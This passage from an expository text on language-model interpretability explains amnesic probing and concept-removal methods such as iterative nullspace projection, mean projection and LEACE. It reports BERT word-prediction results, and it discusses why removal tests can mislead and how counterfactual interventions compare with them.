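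Alignment may also be a result of reliance. If a model learns to judge sentiment by capital letters, the direction that predicts sentiment will come to include capitals. Singh measured alignment during fine-tuning and suggests using it as a warning sign then. No one has yet tested whether alignment in the pretrained model would improve a forecast.

### Removing a feature to test its use

A removal test asks whether a model's behaviour changes when it loses access to a feature. *Amnesic Probing* removes the feature with a method called iterative nullspace projection. A linear probe finds a direction **w** that predicts the feature, and the method subtracts the part of each representation **x** that lies along it:

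**x′** = **x** − ((**w** · **x**) / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats this until no linear probe predicts the feature better than always guessing the most common value.

The test needs two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to check whether losing any similar amount of the representation would do as much damage. The second gives the model the feature's true value again and retrains its output layer. If performance recovers, the lost feature can account for the damage.

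"Amnesic Probing" removed six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common value. Removing this property still left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy. BERT could see the words it was predicting in these tests. With those words hidden, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by about one point.

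### Damage to other features

Removal tests can mislead because a probe may also respond to features that merely correlate with the one it is meant to detect. Suppose a representation has two entries, *m* and *p*, and a classifier's output depends only on the sign of *m*. If a probe for *p* learns the direction (1, 2), removing that direction changes the first entry from *m* to 0.8*m* − 0.4*p*. For an input with *m* = 1 and *p* = 3, the first entry becomes −0.4, which changes the classifier's output. A researcher would wrongly conclude from this change that the classifier used *p*.

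Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can pick up features other than the intended one, even when the intended one predicts its labels perfectly. This can happen because the extra features help the probe separate the two classes by a wider margin. They then trained classifiers on data in which a spurious feature never varied, so using it could not help the classifiers during training. In one case, the task was to recognise contradictions in MNLI and the spurious feature was negation. Removing negation eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation correlated with the label in the data used for removal.

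Repeated removal can also destroy most of a representation. *Amnesic Probing* removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations to erase grammatical relations. *LEACE* (2023) makes the same objection and offers a method that provably removes all linear information about a feature while changing the representation as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares LEACE with repeated removal and with mean projection, which removes one direction for each value of the feature. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

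| Property removed | Original method / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than removing as many random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. The newer methods consistently did more damage than random removal, though much less than the original results had suggested. Accuracy recovered to about 97% when the researchers supplied the true values again.

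More precise removal does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. If two features usually occur together in the data, the difference between the average representation of examples with one feature and that of examples without it also contains part of the other feature. Balancing the data would reduce this problem, as it does for ordinary probes.

Another approach is to change a feature to a different value instead of erasing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested both approaches on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They trained separate probes to check whether an intervention had fully changed the number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the nearby noun ("keys"). All the methods traded one aim off against the other, and none was reliable in every layer, but changing the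 value was much more reliable than removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removal tests whether a model needs the information, while copying in activations from another input tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

To test whether ease of extraction causes reliance, a researcher would have to change how easily a feature can be extracted before fine-tuning, then measure how much the fine-tuned model relies on it. For instance, they could take a pretrained language model and shrink the difference in activations between inputs with and without a spurious feature, which would leave the feature's correlation with the training labels unchanged. The lower layers would probably have to stay frozen, since fine-tuning might otherwise make the feature easy to extract from the text again.
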